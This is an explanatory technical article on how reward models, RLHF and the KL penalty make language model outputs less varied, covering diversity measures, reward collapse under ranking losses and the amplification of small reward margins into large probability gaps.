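# How learned reward models make language model outputs more alike

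## What is a reward model, and how can it make answers more alike?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers train it on preferences, which record which of two answers a person (or another model) picked as better. They then use its scores to train the language model. This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. People mostly prefer the answers of models trained this way, but the answers also tend to become more alike. When such a model is asked the same open question sixteen times, its replies often cover fewer ideas than they did before the training.

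Some of that sameness comes from the training examples and the optimization method. The reward model's scores can also contribute, because a language model trained to get high scores learns whatever patterns raise them.

### From demonstrations to a score

After pretraining, a language model only continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a large base model that was given a sentence about the US president in 2006 to complete. It named George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated web text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar. In supervised fine-tuning, the first step of the pipeline, developers correct this by collecting prompts with good answers and training the model to imitate those answers.

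Good answers take a lot of work to write, though, and for qualities such as tone or politeness there is no single correct reply to write down. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So the second step is to collect preference pairs. In one pair from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, the question is who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and the annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

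The third step turns the pairs into a reward model. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a small layer that produces a single number. They train it under the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how scores relate to choices. For a prompt x and two answers A and B with rewards r(x,A) and r(x,B),

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

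The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 1 means that A wins about 73% of the time, and a margin of 3 means about 95%. Training minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss, the average over all pairs of

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

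This loss depends only on the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change it, so a score of 4 on one prompt can't be compared with a score of 2 on another. Stretching the scores does change the predictions. Doubling a margin from 1 to 2 raises the predicted win rate from 73% to 88%, which can be checked against the data. In principle, then, the spread of the scores reflects how consistently people choose one answer over the other.

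### Training against the score

In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) shows that if the objective contains only reward, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer, or on several only if they tie exactly. Even if a perfect reward model ensured that the top-scoring answer was the best one, the policy would be a poor language model because it could produce no other answers.

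The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference model, normally the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The objective becomes

maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over answers y drawn from the policy π. The KL divergence is the average, over the same answers, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when policy and reference agree and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient β sets the price.

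The KL penalty for always giving the same answer can be small. If a reference model gives a hundred different answers with equal probability, a policy that always returns one of them has a KL divergence of ln 100, about 4.6. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) used β = 0.05, which would make the penalty 0.23 points of reward.

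This objective has an exact solution, the optimal policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The first factor is the reference model's probability for the answer, so an answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. The second factor grows exponentially with the reward, and it grows faster when β is smaller. Z(x) only rescales the results so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Korbak interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and says the penalty keeps tuned models fluent and varied.

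A very large β should therefore return the policy to the reference model and restore its variety, though in practice it may not. When Kirk and colleagues raised the coefficient, performance fell, as they expected, but per-prompt diversity fell too. The formula describes the optimal policy, which reinforcement learning only approximates, so a given training run may produce a different one.

Two other methods use preferences without this reinforcement learning step. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Solve the formula above for the reward and it reads

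r(x,y) = β · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the margin between any two answers. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with the remaining log-ratio, called an implicit reward, and trains the policy directly on the pairs. This leaves no reward network to inspect, but DPO still makes the same assumption about how scores relate to choices.

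Best-of-n uses a reward model without training the policy. A developer draws n answers from a model, scores each with the reward model and keeps the top one. Kirk and colleagues used n = 16 and sampled from the supervised model. The method takes a lot of compute because every reply requires n generations, but it is a useful comparison with reinforcement learning because it uses the same scores only to select answers. If diversity falls under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-n, the drop is probably related to the optimization.

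Post-training now also uses signals besides learned scores. Lambert divides it into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether the final answer is correct. A finished model has usually gone through several of these, so it is hard to attribute its lack of variety to any one of them.

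### How to measure variety

Per-prompt diversity measures how much several answers to the same prompt differ, averaged over prompts. Across-prompt diversity measures how much answers to different prompts differ, using one answer from each. A model that always gave the same apt answer to a given prompt would have zero per-prompt diversity but might have high across-prompt diversity. Kirk and colleagues measured both on summaries of Reddit posts, with 16 outputs for each of 500 posts. RLHF substantially lowered per-prompt diversity on word-based and embedding-based measures, and lowered across-prompt diversity much less. Unless otherwise specified, "diversity loss" means a loss of per-prompt diversity.

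The next choice is what counts as different. Lexical measures compare wording. A common one is expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, which counts the different short runs of words in a set of answers and divides by the number expected by chance in that much text. Embedding measures compare meaning. A network converts each answer into a vector, and the score is the average cosine distance between the vectors, which is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing. A related method uses a classifier to detect whether one answer in a pair implies or contradicts the other.

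Functional-class measures sort answers into kinds and count the kinds. To do this for computer programs, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, ran each program on a fixed set of inputs and treated programs with identical outputs as one, however differently the code was written. For reasoning problems, *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counts the different answers a model gives to each question. Open-ended prose has no equally clear test, so benchmarks offer substitutes such as NoveltyBench's Distinct score, which runs from 1 to 10. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this score alongside a separate one for quality.

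The Vendi Score measures variety as an effective number of distinct answers. It takes the matrix of similarities between K answers, divides it by K, and computes exp(−Σ λ log λ) over the eigenvalues λ. Sixteen identical answers give 1, and sixteen unrelated ones give 16. If twelve answers express one idea and four express an unrelated one, the score is about 1.75 rather than 2, because the second idea appears less often than the first.

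These measures can disagree about the direction of a change. Suppose a user asks four times what to give a friend, before and after some training:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| Buy him a book | Buy him a book |
| Buy him a kite | Novels make lovely presents |
| Buy him a watch | Consider giving something readable |
| Buy him a plant | Try the nearest bookshop |

The answers on the left use 7 different words out of 16, and those on the right use 16 out of 16, so lexical diversity has more than doubled. But the number of gift ideas has dropped from four to one.

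Real models can also become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open family of models, through its training stages. On story-writing prompts, the reasoning variant's lexical diversity score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding diversity score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Shypula and colleagues saw the same pattern in creative writing. Preference-tuned models used more varied wording, but a language-model judge rated their stories as more alike in concept and theme.

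A null result may also reflect the measures used. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in diversity among their instruction-following models, but suspected this was because their measures suit outputs of about a sentence and can be affected by length. Agreement between measures may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Karouzos and colleagues computed their Vendi Score from the same embeddings as their cosine distances, and say the two do not independently confirm each other.

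### Narrowing that helps and narrowing that hurts

Training sometimes aims to reduce variety. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that consistency is better for factual questions and safety rules, while variety is better for creative writing and the portrayal of social groups. On open questions, a single reply can also offer variety by laying out several views. If a model gives sixteen nearly identical replies of this kind, a measure that compares replies to the same prompt will show little variety, even though each reader sees all the views.

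When answers can be right or wrong, removing wrong answers is wanted narrowing, and removing good methods of reaching the right answer is unwanted. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a problem. Eight are wrong in eight different ways, and eight are right by four different methods, which makes 12 distinct answers. If training leaves 16 right answers spread over the same four methods, the count falls to 4 and nothing useful is lost. If training leaves 16 right answers that all use one method, the count falls to 1 and three good methods are lost. A raw diversity score doesn't distinguish the loss of those three methods from the loss of the eight wrong answers.

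Karouzos and colleagues separated unwanted narrowing from the loss of incorrect outputs by measuring embedding diversity twice, over all outputs and then over correct outputs only. A drop that persists among correct outputs is unwanted narrowing, which they call genuine narrowing. It made up 83% of the drop on a test of following formatting instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of programming problems. These percentages describe post-training as a whole. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards, so that stage did not use a separately learned reward model. The 83% figure also probably overstates the harm, because it can include the loss of badly written replies that satisfied every formatting rule.

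Shypula and colleagues gave credit only for variety among valid outputs. One version of their measure divides the number of functionally different valid programs by the number of programs drawn. In the invented example, that gives 4/16 before training, 4/16 after the harmless change and 1/16 after the harmful one. On a pairwise version, preference-tuned models scored higher than both base and supervised models, although researchers often report the opposite. They scored higher because tuning produced many more valid programs. Preference-tuned models therefore give a user more usable variety from a fixed number of draws, even though their valid programs repeat one another more than those of supervised models do.

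### Four properties of the score

The formula for the optimal policy shows how a reward model can cause that crowding. The first factor is the scale of its scores. Rewards enter the formula only as r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL coefficient, β. If the scores spread out while a developer keeps β fixed, the KL penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward.

The margin between two answers' rewards also matters, because it determines how far training shifts their relative odds from those of the reference model. A reward model that exaggerates the margin will make the lower-scoring answer too rare, even if it ranks the two correctly.

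Ties matter because many prompts have dozens of answers that a reasonable person would call equally good. If these answers score exactly the same, the optimal policy keeps them in the reference model's proportions, even if those are uneven. But a reward model with continuous outputs will nearly always score them slightly differently, so training shifts probability toward the higher-scoring ones even though people have no preference among them.

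A reward model is biased when it systematically gives higher scores to answers with some feature that has little to do with quality. Length is a familiar example, which Lambert lists among the complications of RLHF. Such a bias favours the same sort of answer on every prompt where the feature can appear, so it can also make a model's replies to unrelated questions more alike.

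## Why can ranking data give every prompt the same spread of scores?

A reward model's scores should spread differently for different kinds of prompt. If a user asks for the capital of New Zealand, answers that name Wellington should score high and the rest low. If the user asks for a short story about a best friend, the scores should cover a continuous range, because one story can be slightly better than another. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) used these two examples in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* to argue that training on rankings can erase this difference. A reward model that fits its rankings closely enough gives both prompts the same set of scores. They named this effect reward collapse, predicted it mathematically and confirmed it in experiments. Their October 2025 revision added a formal theorem and an experiment with a language model.

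Reward collapse could reduce variety through the gaps between reward scores. If four good stories get scores as far apart as those of right and wrong answers to a factual question, training will favour the top-scoring story as strongly as it favours the right answer.

### How the prompt drops out

Song and colleagues considered data in which an annotator ranks n answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Every two answers in the ranking form a training pair, so four answers give six pairs. For each prompt, the reward model learns to maximize

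Σ U(r_i − r_j), summed over all pairs in which answer i ranks above answer j.

The utility U is an increasing function that sets how much a margin of a given size contributes to the sum. If U(z) = log σ(z), maximizing the sum is the same as minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss. OpenAI used a utility of this form for InstructGPT, which preceded ChatGPT.

The sum depends only on the scores and their order. If a network is flexible enough to give any training answer any score, maximizing the sum means finding the best n scores, which are the same for the prompt about New Zealand's capital as for the story prompt. The network processes the text only to determine which answer gets which score.

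A ranking records which answer is better, but not by how much. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps the gap between two answers' scores small only if annotators sometimes disagree about which answer is better. When one annotator ranks the answers once, the higher-ranked answer in each pair wins every recorded comparison between the two, whether it is a slightly better story or the only correct capital. In both cases, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

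In Song and colleagues' analysis, every score must lie between 0 and 1, so the margins between scores are limited. Raising the second answer's score increases its lead over the third and fourth but reduces the first answer's lead over it. The shape of U determines the best compromise between these margins.

### The scores of four ranked answers

With U(z) = z, the six margins add up to 3r₁ + r₂ − r₃ − 3r₄. The sum is highest when the first two scores are 1 and the last two are 0. This utility doesn't discourage ties, so the scores form two groups.

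With U(z) = log z, a tie is out of the question, since log z falls toward minus infinity as the margin shrinks to zero. The first and last answers get 1 and 0, and by symmetry the middle two get 1 − a and a. What remains to maximize is

2 log a + 2 log(1 − a) + log(1 − 2a),

which peaks at a = (5 − √5)/10, or about 0.28. The utility −1/z penalizes small margins even more heavily and moves the middle scores to 0.68 and 0.32, close to equal steps.

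| Utility U(z) | Scores of four ranked answers | With very many answers |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1, 1, 0, 0 | half at 1, half at 0 |
| log z | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 | Beta(½, ½), crowded near 0 and 1 |
| −1/z | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 | spread evenly |
| log σ(z) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | about 35% or more at each end |
| log σ(4z) | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 | about 3% or more at each end |

The last two rows are both versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Multiplying the margin by four has the same effect as letting the scores run from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 1. On the narrower range the loss produces two groups of scores, and on the wider one it produces nearly equal steps. The shape therefore depends on the range, but for a given range it is the same on every prompt.

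Song and colleagues derived how scores are distributed in long rankings for different utilities U. For U(z) = z^γ, with γ between 0 and 1, the scores approach the distribution Beta((1 − γ)/2, (1 − γ)/2), which concentrates at 0 and 1 as γ approaches 1. For U(z) = −z^(−γ), they approach Beta((1 + γ)/2, (1 + γ)/2), which is flat when γ = 1. For log σ, a share of the answers scores exactly 0 and an equal share scores exactly 1. Each share is at least 1/(κ + 1), where κ is the slope of U at a margin of 0 divided by its slope at a margin of 1.

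### How close the fit has to be

All of these numbers assume a perfect fit, which no real training run achieves. Theorem 1 in the revised paper extends the result to a near-perfect one. It requires scores in [0, 1] and a strongly concave utility, which means that U(z) + μz²/2 is still concave for some positive μ. It also requires that the objective, added up over all the prompts, falls short of its maximum by no more than μnε²/2. Then every training prompt x has a constant c(x) such that

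|r(x, y_i) − r̂_i − c(x)| ≤ ε for every answer y_i,

where the r̂_i are the ideal scores for that utility. In other words, every prompt gets the same spacing to within a small error, although the whole set of scores may sit higher for one prompt than for another.

The theorem doesn't cover U(z) = z, because a straight line isn't strongly concave. With five answers, the middle-ranked answer's score cancels out of the linear sum, so a network could put it anywhere between 0 and 1 without penalty.

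The guarantee requires a very close fit. For log σ(z) on this range, μ is about 0.2, so to guarantee that every score for five answers lies within 0.1 of its ideal value, the total shortfall across the whole dataset must stay below 0.005. For comparison, the best possible sum for a single prompt is about −4.5. But the proof applies to each prompt separately, so a prompt fitted this closely will have the predicted spacing even if others don't. Scores may also come close to that spacing well before the guarantee applies.

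The assumption that scores have a limited range matters, although Song and colleagues introduce it as a convention. The final layer of a typical reward model can output any number. Without a limit, the Bradley-Terry loss on a consistent ranking has no minimum, because doubling correctly ordered scores always lowers it. By the time training stops, the range could be wider for prompts whose order is easy to learn.

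*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a penalty that confined a reward model's scores between −5 and 5, so that the developers would not have to retune reinforcement learning for each new reward model. If scores were strictly limited to that ten-point range, the Bradley-Terry loss would space four ranked answers almost exactly evenly.

### Two experiments

Song and colleagues looked for collapse in a language model by training GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small open model, on answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They used 128 prompts with exactly five ranked answers each, giving 1,280 pairs, and trained for ten passes through the data. The distribution of scores became more concentrated as training went on, which they interpret as reward collapse. A model with 1.3 billion parameters can easily memorize 1,280 comparisons in ten passes, so the experiment shows that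 collapse can happen with real rankings under conditions that favour it, but not how often it happens in practice.

For a more controlled test, they built a dataset in which the true reward was the length of the answer. They took questions from LongForm, a dataset with long answers, and cut each answer to eight different lengths. They randomly made each question either open-ended, with answers spread almost evenly from 10 to 80 words, or closed-ended, with answers of around 30 or around 60 words. A sentence added to each question identified its type, such as an instruction to write either a short answer or a long one. They then trained DeBERTa V3, a network that processes text rather than generating it, on 8,192 of these questions and tested it on 16 others.

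Whenever the researchers used a single utility for all questions, the scores for open-ended and closed-ended questions converged on the same pattern. A reward model that tracked length would have spaced the scores evenly for open-ended questions and grouped them into two clusters for closed-ended ones. The pattern for each utility also matched the theory. The linear utility split the scores into high and low groups, −1/z spaced them evenly, and log σ(4z) tied the top two answers and the bottom two.

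The same patterns appeared on the test questions. This matters because the theorem covers only answers the model has trained on, while a policy keeps producing new ones. But the test had only 16 questions, and they were made the same way as the training data.

### A different utility for each type of prompt

Song and colleagues address this problem by letting the utility function depend on the prompt. In the length experiment, they used −1/z for the open-ended questions and z for the closed-ended ones. During training, the scores became evenly spaced for the open-ended questions and polarized for the closed-ended ones, and this difference held on the test questions. They prefer this method to stopping training early because it is hard to know when to stop, and a model stopped too soon may fail to learn other useful features.

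The experiment shows that developers can control the spread, but not that a reward model can find the right spread by itself, since the researchers chose the utilities and told the network which type each question was. For real prompts, somebody has to supply that label. Song and colleagues suggest asking annotators to rate how open-ended each prompt is, from −1 to 1, while they rank the answers. They also suggest sampling several answers and classifying the prompt as open-ended if the answers vary a lot. The second method could fail if the model that writes the answers has already lost variety, because its stories might be similar enough to make a request for a story look closed-ended.

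Evenly spaced scores can also lead a policy to give one answer almost every time. Suppose a reference model gives four stories equal probability and β is 0.1. With scores of 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0, the optimal policy produces the top story 96% of the time. With scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0, it divides nearly all its replies equally between the two best stories. The second set of scores would better suit a user who wants a variety of good stories, but the prompt-aware scheme uses that pattern only for factual questions. Song and colleagues designed the scheme to make rewards reflect the type of prompt, which is a different goal from making a policy's answers more varied.

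### Do working reward models collapse?

Song and colleagues acknowledge that most open preference datasets have only a few answers per prompt, usually a single pair, rather than long rankings. With one pair, every increasing utility gives the winner 1 and the loser 0. A complete fit would therefore produce the same margin on every training pair, which is a simple form of collapse. The spacing of scores for other answers to the same prompt would still depend on how the network generalizes.

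Generalization can supply some of the information that a single ranking lacks. A network that hasn't memorized its pairs has to score similar pairs similarly. If annotators prefer the livelier of two stories on some prompts and the quieter one on others, the average loss is lowest when the margin between lively and quiet stories is small. The Bradley-Terry loss then works as intended, because disagreement across prompts substitutes for disagreement about a single pair.

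More data per prompt doesn't necessarily bring a dataset closer to the one in the theory. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a training set with 300 pairs for each of 1,000 prompts, but each answer belongs to only one pair. Because no comparisons link one pair to another, a model that fit the data completely, with scores between 0 and 1, would give all 300 winners a 1 and all 300 losers a 0. Any increasing utility would lead to these same scores, so −1/z would no longer produce even spacing.

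Developers also tend to stop training long before the reward model fits the data completely. The InternLM2 developers trained their reward models for one epoch to prevent overfitting. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models compare answers across prompts, used two epochs for one set of experiments. These reward models were trained on each comparison far fewer times than GPT-Neo was.

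Three of the six main reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested had learned from ratings of each answer on a fixed scale, not from rankings. A model that fit such ratings perfectly would reproduce the annotators' spread for each prompt, so Song and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to it. Ratings also show that the spread varies between real prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used 378 prompts with four answers each from the validation set of HelpSteer, a dataset with helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. On 57 of these prompts, all four answers had the same rating. Ranking those answers without allowing ties would have forced an order on them.

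A direct test of collapse would take current reward models and compare the spread of their scores from one prompt to another, over many prompts. Several recent studies run similar tests, but each measures something slightly different.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, the share was 34–64% for their six main models but essentially zero for human ratings. On HelpSteer, it was 45–65% for eighteen released scorers, compared with 26% for human ratings. The models therefore give answers to some prompts much higher scores than answers to others.

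A histogram of scores pooled from many prompts neither confirms nor refutes collapse, because Theorem 1 allows each prompt its own constant c(x). The constant doesn't affect per-prompt diversity, but it can make the pooled scores look wide and varied even if every prompt has exactly the same spacing between scores.

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) examined the distribution of reward scores within single prompts to develop a version of best-of-n that draws more answers for some prompts than for others. It plotted histograms for 12 combinations of a language model and a reward model, on prompts from three datasets. Most of the distributions were smooth, with a few peaks, and some were skewed. The skewed distributions are hard to reconcile with full collapse under a strictly concave utility, which predicts symmetric scores, with a low score to match every high one. The method also beat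 giving every prompt the same number of draws. It would have less to gain if all prompts had the same spread, although it could still benefit from moving draws away from prompts whose first few answers happened to score well.

Faria and Smith (2025) found a different pattern in *Sample, Don't Search*, where they studied the scores of answers sampled independently from a model. With all three of their reward models, the scores for a single prompt formed two bell-shaped clusters. They suspect that the Bradley-Terry loss causes this by pulling preferred and rejected answers apart. However, the histograms they show come from nine grade-school mathematics problems, with 1,024 answers each. An answer to such a problem is either right or wrong, so a good reward model should produce two clusters. Requests for stories would make a better test, because two clusters there would suggest that the loss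 causes the pattern, rather than the question.

The other evidence on shape is narrower. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports scores for every single-token answer to one open question, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scale and range of the scores differed greatly between reward models. Every distribution was also asymmetric, with a longer tail of high scores than of low ones, but this is unsurprising because most tokens are poor answers to any question. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* also examined 8,192 answers to each of four prompts and found that the scores need not follow a bell curve. Those scores came from a fixed reward model that the study used as its standard of quality, and four prompts are too few to show whether score distributions share a common shape across prompts.

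So the direct evidence for reward collapse still comes from small reward models trained long enough to fit the rankings closely. The later measurements suggest that larger, publicly released models don't give every prompt the same spread of scores, but these measurements don't rule out a partial effect, in which story prompts get wider margins than human preferences justify.

### From the reward model to the policy

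Even a fully collapsed reward model affects variety only if it changes what a policy produces, and Song and colleagues never trained a policy on one. They suspected that collapse partly caused GPT-4's poor calibration after RLHF, when its confidence no longer matched its accuracy, but they could not check because they had no access to the model's training.

The closest theoretical link is about how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines reward variance as the variance of the scores of answers the policy samples for one prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers. The paper proves that when the average variance over the training prompts is low, reinforcement learning takes a long time to raise the reward, however accurately the reward model ranks the answers. The minimum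 time is proportional to this average variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes the minimum time ten times longer.

Razin and colleagues treat low variance as a defect because it slows learning, but it could be useful on an open-ended prompt. If a reward model gave a hundred good stories almost the same score, training would do little to steer the policy away from most of them. A collapsed reward model would give those stories the same variance as the answers to a factual question, so training could steer the policy toward the few with the highest scores. The theorem doesn't prove that variety would fall, since it concerns the speed of learning and averages the variance over all prompts.

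A fair test of this on policies would have to turn off any step that rescales the rewards for each prompt. Some reinforcement learning algorithms include such a step, and it can equalize the spread even if the reward model did not. The policies might then behave alike for reasons unrelated to collapse.

A ranking loss can also make a policy's output collapse into repetition. *ECHO* (2026) describes training Llama-2-7B directly on rankings of four answers about driving, without a separate reward model. On 600 unseen lists, the model put the correct answer first 99.5% of the time. Yet within 504 training steps, almost every text it generated repeated one meaningless token, "textt". Fourteen of 17 families of base models collapsed in the same experiment. *ECHO* attributes the failure to hidden offsets, a different mechanism from the shared spacing that Song and colleagues describe. The experiment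 does confirm that near-perfect ranking accuracy doesn't guarantee varied or usable output.

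## How does a small difference in reward become a large difference in probability?

Even a reward model that reproduces people's preferences exactly can make a policy much less varied, because the training objective can amplify a mild preference. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion and the model can answer coffee or tea. When people compare the two answers, 60% prefer coffee, and the reference model already suggests coffee 80% of the time. With perfectly accurate rewards and β = 0.1, the optimal policy suggests coffee 99.6% of the time.

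### The ratio between two answers

To see why, write the formula for the optimal policy once for answer A and once for answer B, then divide one by the other. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. Taking logarithms gives

log(π*(A)/π*(B)) = log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β.

Training multiplies the reference model's odds of A against B by exp(margin/β). The other possible answers don't affect these odds, so the formula holds for any two answers.

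Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60:40 split corresponds to a margin of ln(60/40), or 0.405. The multiplier is therefore 1.5 when β = 1, and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, when β = 0.1. The reference model's odds for coffee are 4 to 1, so the policy's odds are 6 to 1 (86:14) when β = 1 and about 231 to 1 (99.6:0.4) when β = 0.1. The table gives coffee's share of the optimal policy's replies for this reference model and two others.

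| β | Reference 80:20 | Reference 50:50 | Reference 20:80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81% | 51% | 21% |
| 1 | 86% | 60% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

In the table, only β = 1 with an evenly split reference model gives people's 60:40 split. A reference model that starts at 20:80 would need a β of about 0.23 to reach it. If the reference model starts at 80:20, no β can reach it, because the reward also favours coffee and can only raise its share above 80%.

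### Reward scale means nothing without β

Rewards enter the formula only as r/β, so the scale of a reward model matters only relative to β. We can't tell how strongly training will concentrate the policy from β alone, without knowing the scale of the rewards.

For the two drinks, training with β = 0.1 is equivalent to training with β = 1 and a margin of 4.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin that large would mean 98% of people preferred coffee. In Korbak's Bayesian interpretation, where the reward is evidence that updates the reference model, setting β to 0.1 amounts to counting the same evidence ten times.

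In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) suggest a use for this equivalence. A reward model often fits its training comparisons too closely, so its scores may have the wrong scale, and r/β might then represent people's preferences better than r does. For example, if a reward model had doubled every margin, β = 2 would undo the error. This works only when the reward model has multiplied all its margins by the same factor.

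### A tenth of a point

When β is small, a tiny difference in reward can produce a huge difference in probability. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and whose rewards differ by 0.1. With β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the optimal policy gives the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰⁰ times as often as the other, a ratio above 10⁴³. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 0.1 means that only 52.5% of people prefer the higher-scoring answer.

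An experiment with a toy policy, which chose among 100 tokens and trained for 3,000 gradient steps, confirmed this behaviour. With a weak penalty, the policy collapsed onto the token with the highest reward. With a strong penalty, it covered the high-reward tokens better, though still imperfectly, and chose low-reward tokens more often. The penalty's strength, β, divides every reward margin, so raising it to shrink the small margin between two good answers also shrinks the large margin between a good answer and a bad one by the same factor.

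A real training run may stop well short of these ratios. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on user prompts with a learned reward model. One standard reinforcement learning algorithm raised the average training reward from 10.9 to 15.6. On a separate set of creative prompts, the average number of distinct kinds of answer fell only from 4.01 to 3.88, which is within the margin of error. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to 0.192, while lexical diversity rose. The formula describes the distribution that training moves toward, so it can greatly overstate how much variety a particular model has lost.

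### When the preferred answer flips

A higher reward doesn't always make an answer the most likely one, because a different answer may start with a large advantage in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the condition under which the two effects cancel. Setting the log-ratio to zero gives

r(B) − r(A) = β · log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)).

B's lead in reward, in other words, must equal A's lead in the reference model multiplied by β.

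In their example, the reward function has two peaks, or modes. The common mode has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. The rare one has a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95, so it starts out 6.7 times less likely. The two become equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. In the simulation, the policy's preferred mode did switch as β went from 0.15 to 0.10. The formula gives these odds:

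| β | More likely mode | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | common | 4.1 to 1 |
| 0.15 | common | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0.132 | neither | 1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | rare | 1.8 to 1 |
| 0.01 | rare | about 10¹⁰ to 1 |

The optimal policy keeps the probabilities of the two modes within a factor of two of each other only when β is between about 0.10 and 0.21. As β falls below that range, the policy gives the common mode less and less probability, even though its reward of 0.75 might still indicate a good answer.

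Developers usually set one β for all prompts, but the value that makes two answers equally likely differs from pair to pair. For coffee and tea, it is 0.29 when the reference model's split is 20:80. When the split is 80:20, no value balances them, because coffee has both the higher reward and the higher reference probability. When two rewards are equal, β has no effect on the ratio, which then depends only on the reference model. To balance many good answers at once, their rewards would have to rise by exactly the right amount as their reference probabilities fell. There is no reason to expect learned rewards to follow that pattern, though GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting them so that they do.

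### Reversing the KL penalty

Another option is to keep the rewards and change the penalty. The standard penalty, reverse KL, averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's answers, so it becomes very large if the policy almost stops giving an answer that the reference model gives often. Textbooks call reverse KL "mode seeking" and forward KL "mass covering", which makes forward KL sound better for variety.

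That description comes from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. A single bell curve can't match a target with two peaks, so minimizing reverse KL places it on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it over both. But GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a distribution flexible enough to match both peaks will do so whichever KL is minimized, and they argue that language models are closer to this case. The variety of the outputs then depends mainly on the variety of the target.

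Using forward KL as the penalty also changes the target. The optimal policy becomes

π_fwd(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. As β shrinks, Λ moves closer to the highest reward. The denominator for the top-scoring answer then approaches zero, and that answer takes nearly all the probability.

The table compares the two penalties for a pair of answers that are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 1 and 0.9.

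| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 : 47.5 | 52.5 : 47.5 |
| 0.1 | 73 : 27 | 71 : 29 |
| 0.01 | 99.995 : 0.005 | 95 : 5 |
| 0.001 | over 10⁴³ to 1 | 99.5 : 0.5 |

Forward KL favors the higher-reward answer much less strongly at small values of β, because the ratio of probabilities doesn't grow exponentially with the reward margin. Switching to forward KL at β = 0.01 would make the second answer about a thousand times more likely, but it would still appear in only one reply in twenty, even though people have almost no preference between the two.

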